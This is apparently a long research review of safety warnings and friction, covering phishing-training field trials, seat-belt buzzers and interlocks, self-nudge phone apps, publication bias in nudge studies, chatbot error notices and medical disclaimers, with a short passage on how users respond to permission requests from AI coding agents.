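The largest US trial of this practice took place at UC San Diego Health. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight months of simulated phishing emails, sent about once a month to 19,789 employees. The hospital system had randomly divided the employees into five groups. Those in the control group who clicked on a link saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing. Those in the other four groups got training: a page of general tips, a set of questions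 and answers, or a version of either one adapted to the email that had fooled them.

Across ten different emails, an average of about 14 percent of the control group and 12 percent of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The odds ratio for clicking was 0.905, with a confidence interval from 0.863 to 0.950, so the benefit is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The equivalent odds ratio for not clicking is 1.10, nearly the same as the average of 1.11 that Albarracín and colleagues found for interventions aimed at knowledge in other fields.

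The content of the email mattered far more than the training.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An employer without a control group could easily misread such figures. If it sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June, its click rate would fall by more than 25 points even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues point out that several earlier field studies reported improvement over time without a control group.

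The 1.7-point difference may understate the training's effect on those who received it. Only people who clicked saw a training page, so at any given time the trained groups included many who had never seen one. Over the study, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

More than a third of visits to the training ended immediately, and over half ended within ten seconds. Only 24 percent of visitors finished it and clicked the button to confirm that they had. In laboratory studies, where training has looked much more effective, volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on it.

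The question-and-answer format had the most promising result. Employees who had completed it at least once had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on a later email than employees in the same groups who hadn't. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed the page of tips showed no such advantage. But completing the tips only required scrolling down and clicking a button, while the other format required an answer to every question, so the employees who completed it may have been a more careful group. A trial that randomly required some employees to finish the questions would help show whether the format itself reduces clicking.

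The hospital's staff also had to take a general security course every year. People who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year before. This comparison would miss a benefit that never faded, but earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within months.

### Reminders and lessons

Two field studies by ETH Zurich researchers, both with employees of a partner company, help explain why training does so little. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,773 employees for 15 months. Those who got an optional training page after clicking became more likely than untrained employees to fall for later phishing emails. One explanation they consider is that the page gave people a false sense that the company was protecting them.

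They also tested warnings at the top of suspicious emails, which did protect people. Extra detail again added little, since a short, generic warning to be careful worked about as well as one that listed what was wrong with the email.

These warnings appeared only on suspicious emails, and that selectivity may be essential. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) studied a large university hospital and found that a standard "EXTERNAL" tag on emails had no effect or an inconsistent one. The tag shows staff that an email came from outside, but most such emails are harmless. It is much like a general notice on a chatbot, which appears whether the answer is right or wrong.

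In the second Zurich study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) investigated which part of training works. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some employees who clicked got the usual training material, and others got only a message about the possible consequences of failing more tests. This time the training helped compared with no training, but the message alone worked at least as well. The researchers concluded that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. In interviews, even the employees who were most easily fooled said they learned nothing new from the material.

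The comparison doesn't quite prove the lessons were useless, because the message contained a threat as well as a reminder, and the threat may have helped about as much as the lessons did. But two other results also suggest that a lack of knowledge wasn't the problem. Most employees never read the material, and requiring the most susceptible ones to go through it did not significantly improve their performance.

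The first Zurich study found that training pages did slight harm, while the second Zurich study and the San Diego trial found small benefits. None of the three supports the large improvements that laboratory studies suggested.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

An employee who closes a training page after two seconds may be careless, or may have judged correctly that it isn't worth the time. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, defended the second view in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). His argument runs roughly as follows:

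1. Following security advice takes effort, and everyone who follows it pays that cost every day.
2. Few people fall victim in a given year, so the average person would gain little even from perfect advice.
3. Much of the advice is far from perfect. Some of it addresses outdated threats, and some warnings are almost always false alarms.
4. Banks often refund stolen money, so victims may lose little besides their time.
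5. It is therefore often rational for people to ignore the advice.

Egelman and colleagues cite figures from the same period that illustrate the second premise. One estimate was that 0.4 percent of people fell for phishing each year, and another put the cost at $1,244 per victim, which averages about $5 per person a year. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take six hours a year, worth $60 at $10 an hour. On these figures, the precaution would cost twelve times as much as the harm, even if it prevented all of it. Herley estimated that inspecting addresses would cost about a hundred times all phishing losses. A similar calculation applies to checking a chatbot's answers.

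The argument is strongest against advice to be careful all the time and much weaker against a warning that appears only when danger is likely, because the chance of harm is then far higher than the yearly average. Leaving a page the browser has identified as a phishing site takes a second and may protect a bank account. The third premise also has exceptions, even for certificate warnings. Felt and colleagues mention users in Syria who saw these warnings when the telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook.

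Another objection is that the person who takes the risk may not be the one it harms. Staff at the San Diego hospital knew that failing a phishing test wouldn't affect their jobs, and a nurse who fell for a real attack might lose nothing personally, so ignoring the advice can be rational for her. But her click could seriously harm patients by exposing their records or shutting down the hospital's computers. Ho and colleagues note that the US government recorded more than 725 large breaches of health data in 2023, covering over 133 million records.

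This objection gives employers a good reason to ask staff for some of their time, but only if it leads to real protection. A training page that lowers clicks by 1.7 points may still fail Herley's test even when patients' losses are counted, depending on how often real attacks get through and how much damage they do. A warning on suspicious emails is more likely to pass because it takes less time and appears only when an email looks suspicious.

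### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, have introduced a new kind of security prompt. Many of them ask for permission before taking a step that could do damage. An agent that writes software, for example, may ask before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that users of its programming agent approve 93 percent of such requests.

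Most requests from a competent agent are reasonable, and an attentive user would approve those, so a high approval rate doesn't show that users approve without looking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful (both numbers are invented). A careful user refuses 19 of the harmful requests, plus 51 harmless ones because she wants the job done differently, while a careless user refuses one harmful request and 69 harmless ones. Both approve 930 requests, or 93 percent.

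Users refused 7 percent of the requests, so if more than that deserved refusal, they must have approved some that they shouldn't have. The high approval rate also means that most requests interrupt people without changing what the agent does, which is the condition in which the students with the Android phones grew careless. Anthropic published the rate when it introduced a mode in which an automated classifier handles many of these decisions, so that users see fewer requests.

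To learn whether users are paying attention, a developer would have to compare their responses to safe and dangerous requests. It could follow Vance and colleagues by inserting some requests that users should refuse, with safeguards to prevent damage from wrong approvals, and tracking the refusal rate over several weeks. It could also measure how long people take to decide. In Chrome, Akhawe and Felt found that almost half of the users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, hardly long enough to read it. Neither measure would cover users who had switched the requests off.

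## Nudges and friction in cars and on phones

Chrome's redesigned certificate warning changed people's behavior, though many remained confused about the threat. Designers of cars, phones and social media have also tried to change people's behavior without first changing their beliefs. Their methods differ in how much they require of people and how easy they are to bypass.

A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open and is easy to ignore. Friction is a deliberate delay, extra step or obstacle before an action. A lock prevents the action until the person meets some condition. The table applies these ideas to someone who opens a social media app too often.

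| Design | Example | What it demands of the user | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | An article about overuse | Reading, believing and remembering it, then acting on it | Forget it |
| Nudge | Moving the app off the home screen | Almost nothing | Swipe to the next screen |
| Friction | A ten-second wait before the app opens | A little time at every opening | Wait, or switch the delay off |
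| Lock | A block on the app after 10 p.m. | Going without until morning | Remove the block, or use another device |

The boundary between a nudge and friction is not sharp. A seat-belt alarm that sounds until the driver buckles up leaves every option open but is unpleasant to ignore, so it falls somewhere between the two.

### The buzzer and the interlock

New American cars had to have front seat belts from 1968, but few people wore them. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports that before the 1972 models, about one in five occupants used an available lap belt and one in twenty a shoulder belt. Advertising campaigns had achieved little. *Paternalism in Historical Context* reports that in Britain, too, only 30 percent of drivers wore belts in the early 1970s after intensive advertising.

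The US road safety agency therefore turned to technology, as the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes. From January 1972, carmakers had to install either automatic protection, such as air bags, or a warning light and buzzer. Nearly all chose the warning, which ran for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted and the car was in gear. For the 1974 models, the agency required an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

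Robertson (1975), whose results the Transportation Research Board reports, observed drivers at 138 sites in and around six cities.

| Car | Drivers wearing any belt |
|---|---|
| 1972 model, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972 model, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973 model, light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974 model, interlock | 59% |

The buzzer seems to have had almost no effect in these cars, but it worked much better in rental cars. Rental drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips with no device, about 50 percent with a buzzer and 56 percent with an interlock. The difference between the two devices was not statistically significant. *Increased Seat Belt Use as a Result of Improved Seat Belt Systems* (1974), an experiment with employees driving fleet cars, found that the buzzer got about a third of nonusers to wear belts on most trips.

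Bypassing probably explains most of the difference. An owner could permanently silence the buzzer by knotting the belt or fastening it behind the seat, but few people would bother to do this in a car they would soon return. The interlock prevented both tricks by requiring someone to sit down before pulling out or buckling the belt. Its advantage in private cars may have come largely from being harder to bypass.

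Owners soon found ways around the interlock as well. Westefeld and Phillips surveyed 19 cities for the government and found that the share of people in the front of 1974 cars who wore both lap and shoulder belts fell from 64 percent in February 1974 to 41 percent in November. In telephone interviews, 33 percent of drivers said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, most often by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 percent got around it at least some of the time, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. The remaining 54 percent used it as intended, which is close to the 51 percent of people who wore at least one belt in these cars at the end of the year.

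Even then, belt use in the interlock cars was well above that in the 1973 models, in which 28 percent wore at least one belt. The gap was much wider for wearing both belts, 41 percent against 5, but some of that difference must have come from the 1974 cars' new one-piece belt, which joined the lap and shoulder parts.

### How Congress ended the interlock

The interlock angered even people who had nothing against seat belts. In the interviews, 59 percent of drivers had an unfavorable opinion of it. Nearly one in five reported a malfunction, and the most common complaint was that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. Time magazine reported in 1974 that the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to abolish the requirement after a flood of angry mail.

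President Gerald Ford signed the repeal that October, fourteen months after the requirement took effect. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He also gave Americans his "strongest recommendation" to buckle up, the kind of advice that had failed before.

*Public Law 93-492* (1974) barred the agency from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also prohibited dealers and garages from disabling required safety equipment, except interlocks and continuous buzzers.

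Carmakers then had to install a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. The chime had no detectable effect in a test on rental cars at the Phoenix airport, where 13.1 percent of drivers with an eight-second chime wore both belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder. A later federal survey, reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found that belt use had fallen to 29.2 percent in the 1974 cars, many of whose interlocks no longer worked. Being forced to wear a belt had apparently not made it a habit for most people.

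### Laws and later reminders

Belt laws succeeded where the interlock had failed. New York passed the first in 1984, and 42 states had one by 1992. Over those eight years, observed belt use rose from 14 to 62 percent, the Transportation Research Board reports, and by 2002 it had reached 75 percent. Publicity and more comfortable belts may have contributed, but belt use also varied with the details of the law, which suggests that the laws themselves changed behavior. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69 percent in the others, nearly all of which required some other reason for the stop.

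A fine is almost as intrusive as an interlock, and Americans disliked both. In a 1978 survey, they preferred automatic protection in new cars to measures that forced people to buckle up, by two to one. Belt laws passed partly because carmakers lobbied hard for them. Under a 1984 regulation, carmakers would no longer have to install automatic protection if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. Belt laws also couldn't leave a law-abiding driver stranded in a parking lot, as the interlock could.

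Carmakers later developed reminders that were more persistent than the chime but less drastic than the interlock. Ford's BeltMinder, introduced in some model-year 2000 vehicles, starts about a minute after the required chime, and only if the driver is still unbelted. It chimes and flashes for six seconds, pauses for thirty, and repeats for up to five minutes. By 2002 Ford had put it in all its vehicles, and the head of the road safety agency was urging other companies to follow.

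The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since compared an enhanced reminder with an interlock on the gearshift. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the interlock increased belt use more among part-time users. Even so, 6 of the 16 part-time users who tried it got around it at least once, for instance by sitting on the belt until the system switched off. The interlock also blocked all 16 drivers who said they always wore a belt, because they were used to shifting into gear before buckling. Federal law still bars the government from requiring an interlock, but Congress dropped the limit on buzzers in 2012.

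The Transportation Research Board concludes that making a device more effective can make it less acceptable, and that a device may have no effect if people hate it enough to disable it or have it banned. Chatbot companies have less room to annoy users than carmakers had to annoy drivers, because a user can switch to another chatbot in seconds. If a company makes every user confirm that they have checked an answer, it also inconveniences those who would have checked anyway, just as seat belt devices inconvenienced drivers who always wore a belt.

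### A pause that users choose

People may tolerate friction better when they impose it on themselves. The phone app one sec interrupts people when they open apps they have chosen in advance, usually social media. It shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds, and then lets them continue to the app or dismiss it.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, participants turned back from 36 percent of their attempts to open a chosen app. They also made 37 percent fewer attempts by the end than in the first week. Together, the two changes cut actual openings by 57 percent.

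Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen then ran an online experiment with 500 people to find out which part of the interruption worked. Participants could watch real social media clips, and different groups saw different parts of the design. The option to dismiss a clip reduced viewing the most, and the delay also reduced it. The message asking people to think about what they were doing, which was the part most like a warning, did not reduce viewing, at least for clips in an experiment.

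The 57 percent figure probably overstates what the app would do for other people. All the participants had installed it because they wanted to use their phones less. They may have installed it when their phone use was at its worst, in which case it might have fallen anyway. The field study compared them with their own first week instead of with a randomly assigned group without the app. Riedel develops one sec, and Grüning is its lead scientist.

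A randomized trial of a similar app, Wellspent, did include a comparison group. Wellspent shows a full-screen prompt when people reach a time limit they set for themselves. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes* reports that the app reduced the time people spent on their most troublesome social media apps. It did not significantly improve their problematic social media use overall or their confidence in their self-control.

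In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (2024), Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues analyzed data from 1,039 existing users of one sec over an average of 13.4 weeks. Over time, users tried to open their chosen apps less often, but became more likely to continue past the pause when they did. Haliburton and colleagues interpret this as users no longer opening the apps absent-mindedly and using them more deliberately. Habituation could also explain why users increasingly continued, though not why they made fewer attempts.

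When users took breaks from one sec, their use of the chosen apps seemed to rise, then fall quickly once they returned to it, so the pause it adds apparently had to stay in place to keep working. The study recruited through a banner inside one sec, so it missed anyone who had already stopped using it.

The effects of weaker measures can fade even sooner. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* describes a trial that used the iPhone's built-in settings as nudges, which people could easily opt out of. Old patterns of phone use began to return after a few days.

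A review of research on self-control, *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), concludes that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favors, not on whether they know about the nudge. If that is right, a pause before opening a chatbot could help someone who is trying to use it less, but would be less likely to work on a student who wants to finish an essay by midnight. Designers of AI tools have nevertheless tried adding friction to make users think before they accept an answer, a method called cognitive forcing.

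### Asking people to reconsider a reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial in which Twitter tested a prompt on users who had not asked for one. The trial included 219,052 users who had written at least one reply that an algorithm classed as offensive. When users in the treatment group tried to send such a reply, Twitter showed a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. The control group never saw the prompt.

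People in the treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4 percent fewer than the control group's 6.20. The total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt did not discourage people from taking part in conversations.

After seeing the prompt, people sent 69 percent of the replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 18 of the 100, the only change was to disguise a swear word, for example with asterisks. About 17 percent of the prompts therefore led to a cancelled or milder reply.

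The 17 percent figure is much larger than the 6.4 percent figure mainly because the prompt covered only some of the offensive replies. Users in the treatment group wrote about two replies each that qualified for a prompt, and Twitter never prompted anyone more than twice a day. Improving 17 percent of two replies removes roughly 0.3 offensive replies per user, which accounts for most of the overall drop of 0.4. The rest may come from a change in what people wrote later, since 13 percent fewer users in the treatment group wrote a fifth qualifying reply.

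The prompt also lost some of its effect with repetition. Users cancelled 11 percent of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and the rate fell each time after that.

Twitter could limit the prompt to replies that were likely to be offensive because its algorithm was fairly accurate. In a test before the trial, a majority of reviewers judged 95 percent of a sample of the replies it selected to be toxic. A chatbot company copying this design would need a similarly reliable way to identify answers that are likely to be wrong. Otherwise it would have to interrupt users over good answers too.

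### How large nudge effects are

Successful examples like these can mislead readers about how well such designs work in general. The best-known estimate comes from Mertens and colleagues (2022), whose meta-analysis covered more than 200 studies, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. It found an average effect of Cohen's d = 0.43, which is close to medium.

That average is vulnerable to publication bias because studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that found little. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 and many researchers test it with 50 people in each group. In a trial that small, the measured effect must be at least about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant results, every published estimate will be at least about four times the true effect.

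Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines two kinds of statistical model. One estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others. The other checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, a common sign that small studies with unimpressive results are missing. After the correction, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study.

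| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as making facts more visible | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as changing the default option | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect for information nudges, but the data were inconclusive for structural nudges and for all nudges together. The paper therefore doesn't prove that nudges don't work, although its title is easy to misread that way. Results also varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does little. In a separate reply to Mertens and colleagues, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) likewise saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects. Corrections for missing studies are also limited by their assumptions about how many are missing and why.

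DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided that problem by obtaining the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarizes their comparison. Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials from academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication and to academic trials that were too small.

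The nudge units' result is equivalent to a rise from about 17.5 to 18.9 percent, or an odds ratio of about 1.10. Albarracín and colleagues reported almost the same average, 1.11, for interventions aimed at knowledge. The nudge units' result also converts to a d of about 0.05, within the range of Maier's two corrected averages. So ordinary government nudges have about as small an effect as ordinary information. The much larger changes in this area came from stronger designs, such as the interlock, or from people who had asked for help, such as users of the one sec app.

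Early trials on chatbot users may similarly overstate how well warnings work. Researchers can run a small online experiment with a new warning in a few days, and one that finds a large effect is easier to publish than one that finds none. Participants are also seeing the warning for the first time, when it is likely to work best. Chance affects the results of large company trials less, but a company can still choose which of its tests to publish. Twitter funded the trial of its own prompt and employed all three researchers, and outsiders cannot tell how many other prompts the company tried.

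## Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

Chatbot users see general notices more often than any other safety message. On ChatGPT, a line near the text box reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The line is the same whether someone asks about a song lyric or a drug dose. OpenAI changes the wording from time to time. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, quote the second half as "Consider checking important information" in January 2026. In May 2023, every page of ChatGPT carried the line "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The software developer Willison (2023) called that line clearly inadequate in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*. The newer line recommends an action, but users still have to work out which information is important and where to check it.

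Companies give fuller advice on their help pages. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists invented quotations, studies and citations among the chatbot's typical errors, and recommends using ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises users not to treat Claude as their only source of truth and to scrutinize any high-stakes advice. Unlike the notice, these pages name particular kinds of error, but someone about to paste a false citation into a document has no reason to open them.

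AI answers in search results often include no caution in the text. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined the AI summaries Google shows for searches about baby care and pregnancy, and found that 89.4 percent did not suggest asking a doctor.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

A chatbot's answer can also include its own caution, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, asking each question three times. A disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4 percent from 2023 models, 7.5 percent from 2024 models and 0.97 percent from 2025 models.

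The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the choice of models could have exaggerated the trend. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's own models, to 16.5 percent for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Even the early disclaimers were often missing where an error could do the most harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 81 percent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 percent of its answers about drug safety and interactions.

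Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 to 1.05 percent for questions about medical images. The 2025 figure seems to leave out Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which still added disclaimers to 26–69 percent of its answers, depending on the type of image. Including it would raise the 2025 average to about 10 percent.

These figures don't cover advice to see a doctor, which chatbots still give almost every time. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 on 227 questions from real patients. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent recommended consulting a professional, and the recommendation was stronger in more urgent cases. This advice is arguably more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the user something to do.

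*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study of mental health answers, collected 35,055 answers from 41 models and found a disclaimer in 11 percent and advice to consult a professional in 85 percent. The 11 percent does not show a recovery from the earlier study's 0.97 percent, because the two studies asked different questions and counted disclaimers differently. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the earlier study found disclaimers in 81 percent of mental health answers, while the later one found them in 12 percent of answers to people describing their own symptoms. In the later study, 21 of the 41 models included a disclaimer less than 2 percent of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so 91 percent of the time.

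All three studies queried the models through programming interfaces, so they measured the text of the answers, not the permanent notice on the screen.

Companies may have had commercial reasons to drop disclaimers. *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, by O'Donnell, includes an interview with MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that dropping them makes people worry less and use the product more. Disclaimers may also have become rarer as models improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models that diagnosed images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Either way, the loss matters to users only if disclaimers affected what they did.

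### Trials of general notices

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. After reading it, the student could switch. A randomly chosen group saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback. Students switched 15.3 percent of the time without the notice and 15.9 percent of the time with it.

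The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students were also wary of the chatbot from the start. Its advice influenced them only half as much as advisers had influenced people in earlier experiments, so there was little influence for the notice to reduce. Kiyak and colleagues deliberately wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The trial can therefore show whether students followed the chatbot less, but not whether they became better at spotting its errors. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of those given the notice explained why they disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 51 percent of the others. This difference is one hint that the notice made students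 think, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested both ChatGPT's notice and a much fuller warning. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total, most participants read a misleading article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Most of them knew that ChatGPT had written it. Participants then rated how much they agreed with claims like those in the article and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

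In the first experiment, showing some participants ChatGPT's notice after the article had no significant effect on either rating. Others read a 174-word passage before the article explaining that AI text can reproduce human biases and contain falsehoods. This passage lowered general trust in AI by a Cohen's d of roughly 0.4, but changed agreement with the article's claims by less than 0.1.

The second experiment used a 301-word passage warning that AI tools can invent experts and statistics. The new article contained such inventions, including a fictitious professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives raised innovation by 30 percent. Trust in AI fell by about as much as before. Agreement with the claims fell by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. A 77-word correction after the article reduced agreement by 0.36. It identified the article's evidence as largely incorrect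 and summarized criticisms of the theory. People who read both the warning and the correction agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never seen the article.

General skepticism may still have an effect that this experiment was too small to detect. With about 100 people in each group, it would miss a true effect of 0.25 more often than not, and 0.25 is close to the average effect on behavior of making people feel more at risk. The difference between the warning and the correction was not statistically significant either. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted the source still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with its arguments. That would explain why the warning seemed to work best alongside the correction.

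Greussing and colleagues ran a preregistered study, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. They asked 508 people in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read a conversation with a fictional chatbot on the subject. One group also read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

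The notice had no significant effect on how credible people found the information (equivalent to a d of about 0.12) or how trustworthy they found the chatbot (about 0.14). Prior attitudes toward chatbots were far more important. But 55 percent of participants failed a question about what they had been told of the chatbot's sources, so many had probably not taken in the notice. Excluding the participants who failed made no real difference to the results, which suggests that inattention was not the only problem.

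The chatbot's information about sunscreen was also correct, so the notice's lack of effect is not clearly a failure. If the notice had made people doubt the information, it would have moved them toward under-reliance. The study included no false information for comparison, so it couldn't measure how well people told correct information from false.

These three trials measured belief, trust and the choice of a diagnosis, but not whether people looked anything up, although that is the only instruction in ChatGPT's notice. Participants also saw the notice or warning only once, before habituation could set in.

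Two smaller studies are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) proposes that disclaimers can backfire by making an AI system seem honest. In this exploratory survey, 52 people, mostly highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings of short passages of advice about finance, health and AI. Each passage had a small disclaimer, a bold one, a banner at the top or no disclaimer. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. They rated its influence at 3.40 out of 5 when it was bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the question was evidently a poor measure. The evidence that disclaimers create trust consists of written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The idea deserves a proper trial, but the survey did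 not record any decisions or measure overconfidence.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 people about 15 imaginary medical chats. Respondents sometimes reported a stronger wish for a second opinion when a chat included a disclaimer, but not always. The chats with disclaimers also differed from the others in accuracy and tone, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect.

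Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for companies to deploy but have the weakest record. Their evidence includes two of the three trials above. However, they also describe a trial by Bo and colleagues in which a standing disclaimer reduced over-reliance in some conditions, though it did not generally help people rely on the right answers.

A notice about mistakes also covers only one way of getting a bad result. The review cites a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. On their own, the chatbots identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people using their usual sources. Most of that gap must have arisen in the conversation rather than from the chatbots' lack of medical knowledge. For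 instance, people may have left out a symptom or not recognized the right suggestion.

### Naming where a system fails

Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in messages that identify the tasks on which a system tends to fail. Their main example is an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. It involved 225 people and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite photographs and identifying birds. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's suggestion for each item, and a third saw the suggestions with notes on the types of item that the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. It was right on 95 percent of ordinary items, but only 40 percent of items in one weak category and 20 percent in another.

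People who saw the notes did better than people working alone at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds. The two groups did not differ significantly on the satellite photographs, which people working alone got right about 90 percent of the time. The more useful comparison is with people who had the AI but no notes, and the notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy over that group on any of the three tasks. The review's description of a benefit "across three domains" is therefore generous. However, with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

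The notes clearly helped people tell apart two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse than people working alone, because they accepted incorrect ones. Those who also saw the notes avoided this.

The result for hotel reviews is more puzzling. If an AI is right only 20 percent of the time on a question with two possible answers, people can be right 80 percent of the time by choosing the opposite answer. The notes therefore gave people enough information to judge most of those reviews correctly, yet they did not significantly improve accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues think that people didn't know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. Unlike a woodpecker, a fake review is hard for most people to recognize even when they look again.

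A chatbot company could try something similar by showing a note only beside a legal citation or a drug dose, ideally with a link to a source for checking it. The company would have to measure how often its model gets each type of answer wrong and revise the notes with every new model. That is much more work than posting one permanent sentence, and no trial has shown that it would be worth the effort.

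### When checking an answer pays

Users who ignore a general notice may be making a reasonable decision, as Herley argued about people who ignore security advice. Checking an answer pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

In 2025, the head of ChatGPT said that OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check answers, and Free Press Journal put the error rate of the company's GPT-5 model at about 10 percent. The table applies that rate to two questions. The other numbers are invented, with the user's time valued at $15 an hour.

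| | Year a film came out | Dose of a child's medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of catching the error | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from the error | $1 | $10,000 |
| Expected gain from checking | $0.09 | $900 |
| Cost of checking | $0.25 (one minute) | $0.75 (three minutes) |
| Error rate at which checking breaks even | 28% | About 1 in 12,000 |

Checking the film takes almost three times as much effort as it's worth, so the user is right not to bother. Checking the dose is worth over a thousand times the effort, and would still be worthwhile if the chatbot were wrong only once in 10,000 answers. On this arithmetic, "Check important info" is good advice, but many questions fall between these two extremes, and the notice doesn't help users estimate any of the four quantities.

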